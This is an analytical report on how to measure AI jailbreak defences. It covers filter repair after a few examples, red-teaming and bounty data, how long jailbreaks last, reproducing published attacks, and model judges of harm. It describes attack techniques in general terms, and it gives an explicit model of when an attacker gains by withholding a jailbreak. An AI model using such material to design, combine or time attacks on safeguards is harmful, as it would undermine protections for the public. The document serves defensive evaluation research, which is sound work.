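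The attacks that got past Anthropic's earlier filters also used known techniques. Some combined two of them, splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces and disguising the answers. A classifier trained on each technique separately could still miss the combination, so an attack can be new to a defence even when every technique in it is known.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the seven-hour attack in its comparison was novel. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's filters on a set of 25 harmful biology prompts and found that between 92% and 100% of its attempts got through, while most of the other jailbreaks almost never did.

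This contrast may partly arise because many of the jailbreaks had come through Anthropic's own bounty programme, so the company could have already trained its filters on them. The automated method searches for new attacks against whatever filter is in place, so retraining on its earlier output may not stop it for long. The figures are for attempts that the filter didn't block, which may include some that the model refused or answered badly.

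### Repairing a filter after one example

If attackers eventually break every system, the speed of repair matters as much as the time to the first break. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench to measure how well a defence recovers after its operator has seen only a few examples of an attack. They used six techniques against three models, each behind an input filter called Llama Guard 2:

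| Technique | What it does, in general terms | First published | Target models older than the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Encodes the request | August 2023 | None |
| PAIR | Uses a second model to reword the request until it works | October 2023 | None |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside another task | November 2023 | None |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | April 2024 | Mistral-7B |
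| Crescendo | Builds up to the request over several messages | April 2024 | Mistral-7B |
| Skeleton Key | Persuades the model to add a warning instead of refusing | June 2024 | All three |

The target models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from December 2023, Llama-3 8B from April 2024 and GPT-4o from May 2024. Only Skeleton Key is newer than all of them, and all six techniques were public before the study came out in November 2024. The benchmark therefore only simulates the arrival of new attacks. This matters less when testing repair than when testing resistance, because the attacks still worked when the test began. The exception was Many-shot, which never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers left out that pairing. They also had to adapt Many-shot to get past the filter in front of the other two models.

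For each technique, the defender received one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it with different harmful requests, a step that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They compared five ways of using this material:

- fine-tuning the filter on the attacks and on harmless prompts
- having a language model write text-matching rules that block the attacks
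- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the filter the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt
- adding a reminder to each user's prompt that steers the model away from complying

The researchers tested each defence on new harmful requests that used the same technique, and on altered versions of the technique, such as one with a different code or a longer list of examples.

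Fine-tuning worked best. Averaged over the three models, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the original techniques and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Text-matching rules also reduced it more than 15-fold for the original techniques but did much worse on the altered ones, as one would expect of a defence that looks for particular wording.

When the researchers fine-tuned the filter on the single examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on the full set of imitations cut the rate to about 1.3%. A reduction this large may be harder to achieve with a truly new technique. Three of the six techniques date from 2023, so the training data of the model that wrote the imitations may have described them.

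All five defences also refused more harmless prompts than before. The increase was smallest for fine-tuning, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level. But the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection the filter had probably never trained on before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement may come from the filter adapting to that collection. They also used a version of WildChat with inappropriate content removed, so the test didn't measure how often the repaired filter would refuse legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

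RapidResponseBench is strong evidence that a filter can learn to block a known technique from very few examples. It doesn't test whether the repaired filter resists techniques other than the six in the benchmark. The altered versions of those six were part of the benchmark's design, so nobody devised new attacks against the repaired filters. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the repair worked might be able to exploit it.

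### Training on the first half of a campaign

Anthropic tried the same method on attacks by real people. It took about 16,000 prompts from its early red-teaming, split them in half by time stamp, and trained a filter on imitations of attacks from the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a replayed date split, and it is more realistic than most because people wrote all the attacks to get past a version of the same defence. But participants often work on one idea for days, so many attacks in the second half were probably refinements of attacks in the first. The attackers were also trying to beat the old filter and could not adapt their attacks to the new one.

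If the two halves were equal in size, the second contained about 8,000 prompts, of which about 42 (0.53%) succeeded, down from roughly 880 before. However, if any of the 42 used a method that also worked for other questions, an attacker could have reused it.

After the repair, the filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected that adding more harmless biology questions to the training data would lower this rate.

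### Measuring recovery time

Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could add days. Anthropic estimated that such adjustments often take between one and ten days in total, and that fixing a basic design flaw exposed by an attack could take weeks or months.

These estimates leave out the time before the operator learns of the attack. If an operator discovers a jailbreak on 21 March that was first used on 1 March, and releases a repaired filter on 24 March, the repair took three days but the system was exposed for 23. The date of first use is often unknown, especially when attackers keep a method secret. Peng and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by assuming that the operator can recognise harmful answers after the model has given them.

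A system's exposure depends on how often jailbreaks appear as well as how fast they are fixed. If each public jailbreak works for *R* days and a new one appears every *C* days, with no overlap, the system is exposed for *R*/*C* of the time. Anthropic expected highly effective, public universal jailbreaks to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. If repairs took one day, it could meet that expectation even with a new jailbreak every five to ten days. If repairs took ten days, new jailbreaks could appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days. This was a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the dates needed to check it.

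Recovery time can be hard to measure in real cases. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 after researchers reported a bypass. Its 19 days offline don't measure how long the repair took, because Anthropic also had to wait for the government to lift its export controls. Withdrawing the model ended the exposure immediately but cut off every legitimate user. Anthropic describes the bypass as minor and says weaker models could find the same software flaws. As of 30 June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

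A fast repair can still make a product worse if it causes more false alarms. The Decoder reported that users had already complained about Fable 5's restrictions before the new classifier began to flag more harmless coding requests. A recovery time, like a miss rate, is therefore informative only alongside the change in false alarms.

Developers can't quickly patch against some attacks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a basic capability that would take a long time to patch. Developers of models with downloadable weights can't repair the copies that people already have, and users can remove any separate filter, as AISI points out.

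Recovery time is also a poor predictor of how long the repair will last. A better test would be to give the repaired system back to the same attackers and measure how long they take to break it again. A filter that is repaired in a day but broken again two hours later offers much less protection than one that takes a week to repair and then holds for three months.

A developer that doubts its filters can also delay the release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause prevents public misuse of the unreleased models, but it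 also means that Anthropic has to rely on staff, invited testers and bounty hunters, rather than the public, to find their weaknesses.

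## Which later attacks come to light, and how new they are

The organiser of a red-teaming campaign can record every attempt, but nobody has a complete record of the jailbreaks that people invent elsewhere. A test that splits attacks by date can therefore use only the ones that became known. It measures resistance to new attacks only if the known attacks resemble the unknown ones and later attacks really differ from earlier ones.

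### From invention to test set

Bounty programmes, like researchers who publish their attacks, favour attacks that work. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, tests every submitted prompt on all the models it covers and bases its rewards on severity and impact.

Many strong attacks also stay out of public collections, and Zhu and colleagues note that earlier studies relied mainly on attacks from academic papers.

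Programmes occasionally publish totals. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes running 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks against successive Anthropic models. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing.

Hall is probably right that Anthropic's defences have steadily improved, but a catalogue of attacks that beat older models would tend to do worse on a new one even if its developer had improved nothing, because many jailbreaks work only on particular models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on 12 models, and only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least 90% of the time on every model. A jailbreak that was reliable on one model was less likely to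 work on models built on a different base model than on those with the same base.

Developers may also repair a weakness before the public hears of it. Davies describes how the UK institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reported them and helped fix them. Someone who later runs a published attack on the current service may therefore be testing a repaired system. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), for example, describes a new attack that its researchers tested in May 2026, disclosed to developers, and later tried on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much less effective on that model but still sometimes worked. The disclosure, general improvements in the newer model, or both could have caused the drop.

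*Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind the JailbreakHub collection, sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts into groups with similar wording. One group took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly in case developers noticed them.

Attackers can secretly use software flaws for much longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 flaws that attackers used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. If jailbreaks follow a similar pattern, people could be using one for many months before it becomes common.

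### When an attacker should wait

An attacker who expects better models may have a reason to save a good jailbreak. An essay from 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, turns this idea into a simple model. Let *d* be the number of months the attacker waits, *h* the jailbreak's half-life and *τ* the time in which models' capabilities double. The chance that the jailbreak still works after *d* months is 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>. A successful attack is worth one unit today and gains another unit with each doubling, so its value after *d* months is 1 + *d*/*τ*. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting:

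*U*(*d*) = (1 + *d*/*τ*) × 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

The best delay is where this curve stops rising. Its slope is

2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup> × [1/*τ* − (ln 2/*h*)(1 + *d*/*τ*)]

which is zero when 1 + *d*/*τ* = *h*/(*τ* ln 2). Solving for *d* gives:

best delay = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, which produces these results:

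| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with 1 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 77% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |

Waiting raises the expected value only if the half-life is longer than *τ* ln 2, or about three months. Even with a half-life of six months, the gain is only 22%, so a small change in the assumptions could eliminate it.

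The value of *τ* comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, such as 50%. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an update changed the estimated doubling time for this length since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. With the older figure, the best delay for a six-month half-life would be 3.2 months instead of 4.4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the doubling time for the most capable models is uncertain.

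### How well the timing model holds up

How long an attacker should wait depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of capability adds the same value. If each doubling instead doubled the value of an attack, an attacker with a six-month half-life should never stop waiting, because the value would always grow faster than the chance of failure. If a better model were no more useful for the crime, the attacker should act immediately. According to the essay, the true relationship could be steeper or flatter than a straight line.

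The model also assumes that the attacker uses a jailbreak only once. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) had already separated two probabilities that the essay combines. *Persistence* is the chance that a method of attack still works after a period when the attacker doesn't use it, and *stealth* is the chance that it still works after a period when the attacker does.

The distinction can reverse the essay's advice. Suppose an attacker can use a jailbreak today, when success is worth one unit, and again in 4.3 months, when it is worth two. If unused jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, this one has a 61% chance of still working then, so waiting is worth 2 × 0.61 = 1.22. Using it both times is worth 1 + 2*S*, where *S* is its stealth. Waiting is better only if *S* is below about 0.11, meaning that one use would almost certainly ruin the jailbreak. That may be true of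 an attack that makes headlines, but it is less likely for one hidden among millions of ordinary conversations.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the stakes vary unpredictably from year to year, and the attacker chooses how high they must be before acting. In one example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and an unused method has an 80% chance of surviving each year. If using the method leaves it only a 10% chance of surviving, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3. If using it doesn't reduce its chance of surviving, the attacker should act whatever the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev also conclude that attackers whose stakes never change, such as thieves who sell credit card details, should act as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible.

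Attackers have the most reason to hide a jailbreak when they expect a rare, valuable opportunity and think they will get only one chance. A public archive probably contains many attacks by hobbyists and ordinary criminals but few by patient, well-funded groups. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that such groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but gives no documented case.

Rivals make waiting less attractive. The half-life should include the risk that somebody else finds the same jailbreak, but that risk depends on how many others are looking and whether they are also waiting. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, and then a rival learns of it. If the rival is as likely to ruin it in any month as all the other causes combined, the half-life falls to three months and the best delay falls to about one day.

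Attackers don't know the half-life in advance either. If they knew it was seven months, the best delay would be 5.8 months, and waiting that long would raise the expected value by 32%. If it were equally likely to be two or 12 months, the average would still be seven, but no delay would raise the expected value by more than 2%.

The case for waiting is therefore weaker than the formula suggests. The essay also argues that some people with the skill to write strong jailbreaks haven't tried, because current models are not useful enough to them. This point may be more important for testing, since a collection of today's attacks can't include any that these people might write later.

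### How long do jailbreaks last?

The best public data on jailbreak lifetimes is old. In *Do Anything Now*, about 91% of the groups of jailbreak prompts had fewer than nine prompts, and people shared these for 42 days on average. For larger groups, the average was 208 days. These figures measure how long people kept posting the prompts, which could be longer or shorter than the time the prompts worked.

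The researchers also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% |

No single half-life fits these results. The first two figures would imply a half-life of over nine years, and the last two a half-life of less than two months. Over the whole period it would be three months, which is almost exactly the point at which waiting becomes worthwhile in the essay's model. A sudden update by the developer explains the results much better than gradual decay does.

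The November version refused even harmless questions, such as simple sums, when they came with one of the blocked prompts. It had probably acquired a filter that recognised the prompts themselves. Rewording the prompts or adding typing errors raised the average success rate to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. The techniques still worked after the specific prompts were blocked, so understanding why a prompt worked was useful to an attacker for longer than a copy of the prompt.

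Some of the prompts were newer than the systems they were tested on. The researchers included the latest prompt from each group, and in five groups that prompt appeared after 6 November. Reporting results by prompt date would have made the study a small temporal holdout, but they didn't do this.

Hall's counts are more recent but don't give a half-life, because Hall doesn't state the size of the catalogue, when each jailbreak entered it, or whether the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 were among the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. If they were, 70% of the 130 still worked on Opus 4.8. At most 12% of the 91 are known to have worked on the next model, although the unfinished test may have missed some.

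Bounty programmes could produce better estimates from duplicate reports. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) did this for flaws in the software behind Chrome and Firefox. It measured the time between the first report of a flaw and each duplicate, and estimated the chance that an unpatched flaw would be rediscovered on a given day. The same calculation for jailbreaks would show how quickly independent attackers find the same technique, which is one part of the half-life.

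Software flaws may be a poor guide to how long jailbreaks last. The timing essay cites an estimate that the median undisclosed flaw survives for about five years. With a half-life that long, an attacker following the formula would wait almost seven years, and by then the models would be very different.

### Which way the missing attacks push the result

The various forms of selection don't all bias a test in the same direction:

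| What happens to attacks | Effect on the test set | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish only successes | Failed ideas are missing | Weaker than it is |
| Bounty programmes keep findings private | Strong recent attacks are missing | Safer than it is |
| Developers patch before publication | Some attacks meet a defence already trained on them | Safer against new attacks than it is |
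| Attackers keep jailbreaks secret or wait | The most valuable attacks may be missing | Safer than it is |
| Skilled people have not yet tried | Their attacks don't exist yet | Safer than it will be |

Suppose people invent 100 techniques after a model's release. Ten of them succeed 80% of the time and the other 90 succeed 2% of the time, for an average of 9.8%. If researchers publish all ten strong techniques and ten of the weak ones, a tester will measure an average success rate of 41%. If they publish the same ten weak techniques but keep eight of the strong ones secret, the tester will measure 15%.

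The second figure is much closer to the true average, but only because two errors nearly cancel. It also leaves out most of the danger, because the tester has never seen eight of the ten techniques most likely to do harm. Testing with a published collection can reveal that a model is vulnerable but can't establish that it is safe from other attacks.

### Recombination or invention?

Delayed publication can also make an older attack look new. If an attacker invents a technique in March and reveals it in July, it looks newer than a model released in May. In software, a zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has disclosed, but *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) concludes that such attacks seldom involve new behaviour.

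Many later jailbreaks are built from earlier ones. FAR.AI's methodology paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a single technique a "primitive", a combination of several a "composite", and a composite with all its details fixed a "variant". Its researchers took most of their techniques from public sources and built attacks by combining them. *Do Anything Now* found something similar in 2023. The earliest large group of prompts told the chatbot to play an unrestricted character, and a later group added several other strategies. The average prompt length rose from 426 tokens to 934. The slow change in popular jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues recorded that year is consistent with this pattern.

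*Claudini* (2026) traced the origins of attacks in more detail, in an experiment where AI agents designed them. The attacks were algorithms that search for text to add to a prompt, using access to the target model's internal calculations. The agents started with more than 30 published algorithms and repeatedly proposed, tested and revised new ones. Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. Few ideas were new, and those mainly helped a search escape when it got stuck.

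The agents also did much worse without the library. On a test task where a lower score is better, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could still search the internet.

Recombined attacks can be hard to stop. Against an OpenAI filter model, the agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm.

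The experiment is also weak evidence about human inventiveness. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents, because each agent had to run a complete attack to learn whether an idea was any good. All the algorithms belonged to one family, while a person might have tried something quite different.

Automated searches can sometimes do more than combine earlier attacks. *RedDarwin* (2026) lists ten attacks that its system found without a prescribed starting point, separately from those it made by combining two earlier ones. Several of the ten changed the structure of the task given to the model instead of adding another disguise to the request. The system could still draw on its existing attacks and their results when it created these ten.

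New products can also make new kinds of attack possible. The timing essay's definition of a jailbreak includes systems that split a harmful task among several AI agents so that no single agent sees the whole task. A defence trained on the role-play prompts of 2023 would have learned little about this. Zaro's network detectors did well on later examples of familiar attacks but badly on withheld families of attack, which shows how much worse detection can get when the kind of attack changes.

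Much of the disagreement about whether a jailbreak is new depends on how broadly one defines a technique. Nearly every jailbreak counts as old if the technique is defined as "hiding the request", and as new if it is defined by its exact wording. A useful definition for a defender helps them predict whether training on earlier attacks will help against the next one.

### The overlap among 32 papers

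How a model processes attacks might provide such a definition. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* collected 1,494 prompts from 32 jailbreak papers published over two years and ran them through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The study recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at a middle layer just before the model began to answer each prompt, then reduced each set of activations to a point on a two-dimensional map. Prompts from different families of attack often landed close together, even when their wording had little in common.

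The overlap suggests that the model treats many different-looking attacks similarly. If so, training on early families might protect it against later ones. But the overlap doesn't establish this, for several reasons.

Points that look close on a two-dimensional map can be far apart in the full space, just as two aircraft at different heights can appear to touch on a radar screen. The map must retain less than 73% of the variation, because the researchers retained only that much with 25 dimensions in another part of the study.

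The activations just before the model answers may also reflect that it is about to comply with a harmful request, rather than which technique persuaded it. All the prompts were jailbreaks, and the researchers chose a model with weak safety training, which would comply with many of them. Two different techniques could therefore produce similar activations, and blocking one may not block the other.

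Attacks that overlap in one model may also not overlap in another. The same paper found that two models organised the same set of mathematics problems quite differently, and the study of 12 models found that few jailbreaks work reliably on all of them. A defence that generalises from early to late attacks on Mistral could fail to do so on other models. Safety training also changes the activations, so attacks that overlap before training may no longer overlap afterwards.

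The researchers did test whether the map was useful for choosing training examples. They fine-tuned the model on small sets of jailbreaks, chosen either at random or so as to spread them out across the 25 dimensions, and counted refusals on two sets of 2,000 attacks:

| Training jailbreaks | WildJailbreak refusals, spread out | WildJailbreak refusals, random | Combined-technique refusals, spread out | Combined-technique refusals, random |
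|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Spreading the examples out helped a little in every comparison, but the number of examples mattered far more. With both methods, examples could come from any of the 32 papers, so a training set could include both early and late attacks. The result does not show whether early attacks alone would have been enough.

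Because the papers are dated, researchers could train the model only on jailbreaks from the first year, measure how far each later family is from them in the full set of activations, and then test the model on the later families. If the trained model resisted the closest families most often, distance in activations would be a useful measure of novelty. If distance made no difference, the overlap would be of little use to a defender.

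### Grading novelty before scoring

Testers can start with a simpler measure. They could build a library of techniques that were public before the tested system's cutoff date, and give each later attack one of four grades:

| Grade | How the attack compares with the library |
|---|---|
| 0 | A known prompt with a new payload |
| 1 | A known technique or combination with new wording or settings |
| 2 | A new combination of known techniques |
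| 3 | At least one technique that is missing from the library |

The testers would first fix the library and how broadly it defines each technique. Two people who have seen no test results would then grade every attack independently, and a third would settle any disagreements. The testers would run the attacks only after the grading was finished, because graders who knew an attack had worked might be tempted to call it new.

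A grade of 3 should also require a search for earlier examples. FAR.AI describes its list of techniques as a representative working set, so an attack missing from it could still be old. Crescendo, for example, had partly anticipated the past-tense attack.

The following invented results show what the grades would add. Two filters face the same 200 later attacks:

| Grade | Attacks | Missed by filter X | Missed by filter Y |
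|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 120 | 6 (5%) | 30 (25%) |
| 2 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 8 (13%) |
| 3 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 2 (10%) |
| Total | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

The two filters would score equally well on an ordinary date split. The grades show that filter X has learned familiar techniques well but generalises badly, while filter Y handles unfamiliar techniques better but misses many old ones. More training on known attacks would probably help Y a great deal and X much less. The 20 attacks with the highest grade are too few for a precise estimate, but if the attacks are independent, the gap between 16 misses and two is too large to plausibly be chance.

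Outsiders can build such a library only from public attacks. A developer may already know a technique they grade as new from its bounty programme, and a filter that stops the technique may have been trained on examples of it. Developers could check the grades against their private records and report how many are too high, without publishing the attacks.

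## Dating, reproducing and scoring new attacks

An evaluator testing a new jailbreak has to find out when it appeared, rebuild it faithfully, run it on a system that stays the same throughout the test, and decide which answers count as harmful. A mistake in any of these steps can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

### When did the attack appear?

A jailbreak can have several dates. Fang and colleagues date PAIR, which uses one model to reword requests to another, to October 2023, when its paper first went online. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, cites the same paper from the proceedings of a 2025 conference. A model released in 2024 is older than PAIR only if the conference date is used.

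Papers often come last in a sequence of events, and different people hold the evidence for each one:

| Event | Best evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Notes and logs of early attempts | The inventor |
| First use | Records of traffic | The operator of the attacked system |
| Private report | A bounty or disclosure ticket | The person reporting it and the developer |
| First public post | An archived copy of the page | Anyone |
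| Paper | The dated first version | Anyone |

These records show only that an attack existed *by* a certain date, but a temporal holdout needs evidence that the attack didn't exist *before* a certain date. A secure time stamp doesn't provide that evidence. If an inventor publishes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the attack's text) in March and reveals the text in July, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the attack existed in March, but the inventor may have written it a year earlier. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions to settle disputes and preserve researchers' credit, and a hash is enough for those purposes.

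Logs of the inventor's failed attempts are better evidence that work on the attack began after the model was trained, especially if they include answers from the version being tested. But someone else may have had the idea earlier.

Whether an attack is a fair test of resistance depends on the earliest date when the developer could have trained against it, not on when it was invented. An attack that its inventor has kept secret since 2024 is still a fair test of a system built in 2026, though it can't be used to measure how attacks have changed since. But if a bounty hunter reports a technique to the developer in March, the developer's safety training ends in May, and the technique becomes public in July, an outsider would see only the July post and wrongly treat the technique as unseen.

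A cautious tester can record two dates for each attack: the earliest trace of the technique and the first confirmed copy. If both dates are after the system's cutoff, the attack goes into the holdout. If the cutoff falls between them, the tester can report the results with and without that attack.

### Which system did the tester attack?

Developers rarely publish the date when their safety-training data ends. Testers also can't be sure that a hosted model, which runs on a company's own computers, stays the same from one day to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice.

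Using models with downloadable weights helps only if the tester also controls the computers that run them. Maple and colleagues chose ten such models but ran them through a hosting company, Together AI. They lost access to two when the company changed its service shortly afterwards.

Model names are also an unreliable way to identify models. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had helped write the attacks, since the attacks might suit it unusually well. After running the benchmark, they found that they had tested a compressed version of one of these models under a slightly different name. They plan to compare model weights in future.

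If a model version is no longer available, a closely related model is not an adequate replacement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* concludes that even a model retrained on the same data may need its own red-teaming.

Testers can look for unannounced updates by running the same older prompts at the start and end of a test. If 20 of 200 succeed on Monday and two on Friday, the system has almost certainly changed. A smaller difference could be chance, because models choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. Similar results on the older prompts don't rule out an update, because the developer may have blocked only the new attack.

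### Using up a holdout

The test itself can prompt such an update, because sending a new jailbreak to a hosted model lets the company store, study and train on it. Maple and colleagues used downloadable models partly to control who kept the prompts.

Publishing an attack gives every other developer the chance to obtain it. A holdout therefore expires for each developer on the earliest date that developer could have obtained the attack. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk project, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifetime.

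An expired attack is still useful as a control. *For Research Purpose Only* ran four older attacks alongside its own in a follow-up test on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the older attacks succeeded on any of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, according to either of two judges. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The system was therefore well protected against those four attacks, but its safeguards stopped some of them before they reached the model, so the result is weaker evidence about the model itself.

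### Rebuilding an attack from its description

A new attack often reaches the evaluator as a paper or post, which someone has to turn into working code. According to Fang and colleagues, adding an attack to a benchmark by hand takes weeks or months, during which the tested system may change.

Their AI agents took 28.2 minutes on average to reproduce an attack. One agent plans the program from the paper, a second writes it, and a third checks it line by line against the plan. If the finished attack's success rate is at least ten percentage points below the one reported in the paper, another agent looks for the fault and tries to fix it.

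Averaged over 30 attacks, the reproduced success rate was only 0.26 percentage points above the published one. But this average conceals a difference between attacks with and without usable code from their inventors:

| Authors' code | Attacks | Average gap from the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 22 | +2.0 points |
| Not available | 8 | −4.5 points |
| All attacks | 30 | +0.26 points |

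The gaps for single attacks ranged from −16 to +20 points, and six of the 30 exceeded ten points in either direction. The standard deviation across all 30 was about eight points. Averaging over 30 attacks reduces the error to about 1.5 points, but a tester with only one new attack can't do this. If the rebuilt attack succeeds 40% of the time, the original's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 56%, two standard deviations either way.

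Some of this variation is probably chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 85%, two runs of the same code, each on 50 different requests, would typically differ by about seven points. The repair step also made the average look better, because it applied only to attacks that had come out too weak. This step needs a published success rate as a target, which a truly new attack may not have.

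An attack rebuilt without its original code can be much less successful. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code too. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one multi-message attack, the difference was 48.6 points. The papers had left out details such as default settings and the exact format of the prompts. A tester who had only the paper might have mistaken a faulty copy of the attack for resistance by the model.

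Before testing the target model with a rebuilt attack, the tester can run the attack on a model known to be vulnerable to it, preferably the one its inventor used. If the attack fails there too, the copy is probably faulty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this check a positive control and argues that nobody can interpret a failed attack without one.

It also matters how often the attack beats safe systems. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

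(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, one failure cuts the odds to a ninth. If *q*<sub>0</sub> is 85%, it cuts them only to two-thirds, because the attack hardly distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones.

### Can a model judge the answers?

Even after reproducing an attack exactly, researchers have to score the models' answers, and there are usually too many for people to read. The choice of scoring method can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and sent them to three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a model judge looked for specific and convincing help. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50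 answers chosen for scoring by another method only translated the request back into English.

Model judges also make serious mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. (Its introduction gives 6,442, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.) Four models produced the answers in response to direct requests and four kinds of attack. People rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully the model complied, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

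The researchers then made a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A widely used judge from HarmBench correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Another judge's score for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

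These figures don't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. A fifth judge had already flagged every answer in the audit as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches 78% to this number, but it also reports that low ratings were the most common, which fits 22%.)

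Huang and colleagues tested the HarmBench judge on a different set of answers and found that it was right 79.7% of the time, but only 52.7% of the answers it counted as successful attacks really were successful. The two studies are more consistent than they first appear, because a judge can be right about most answers but wrong about many of the apparent successes, which are the answers an attack success rate counts.

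*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes correcting the measured success rate by multiplying it by the share of answers flagged by the judge that are actually harmful. If the measured rate is 40% but only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can understate an attack's success rate.

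### Why new attacks are harder to score

The audit didn't compare new attacks with old ones. Two of its attacks, GCG and PAIR, date from 2023, and the judges performed poorly even on answers to direct requests. The argument that judges do worst on new attacks is therefore indirect, but there are good reasons to believe it.

A judge learns what harmful answers look like from earlier examples, and a new attack may produce answers in a form those examples don't cover. The people who check the judge may not have seen that form either. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled answers, but none came from two attacks they added after finalizing the set.

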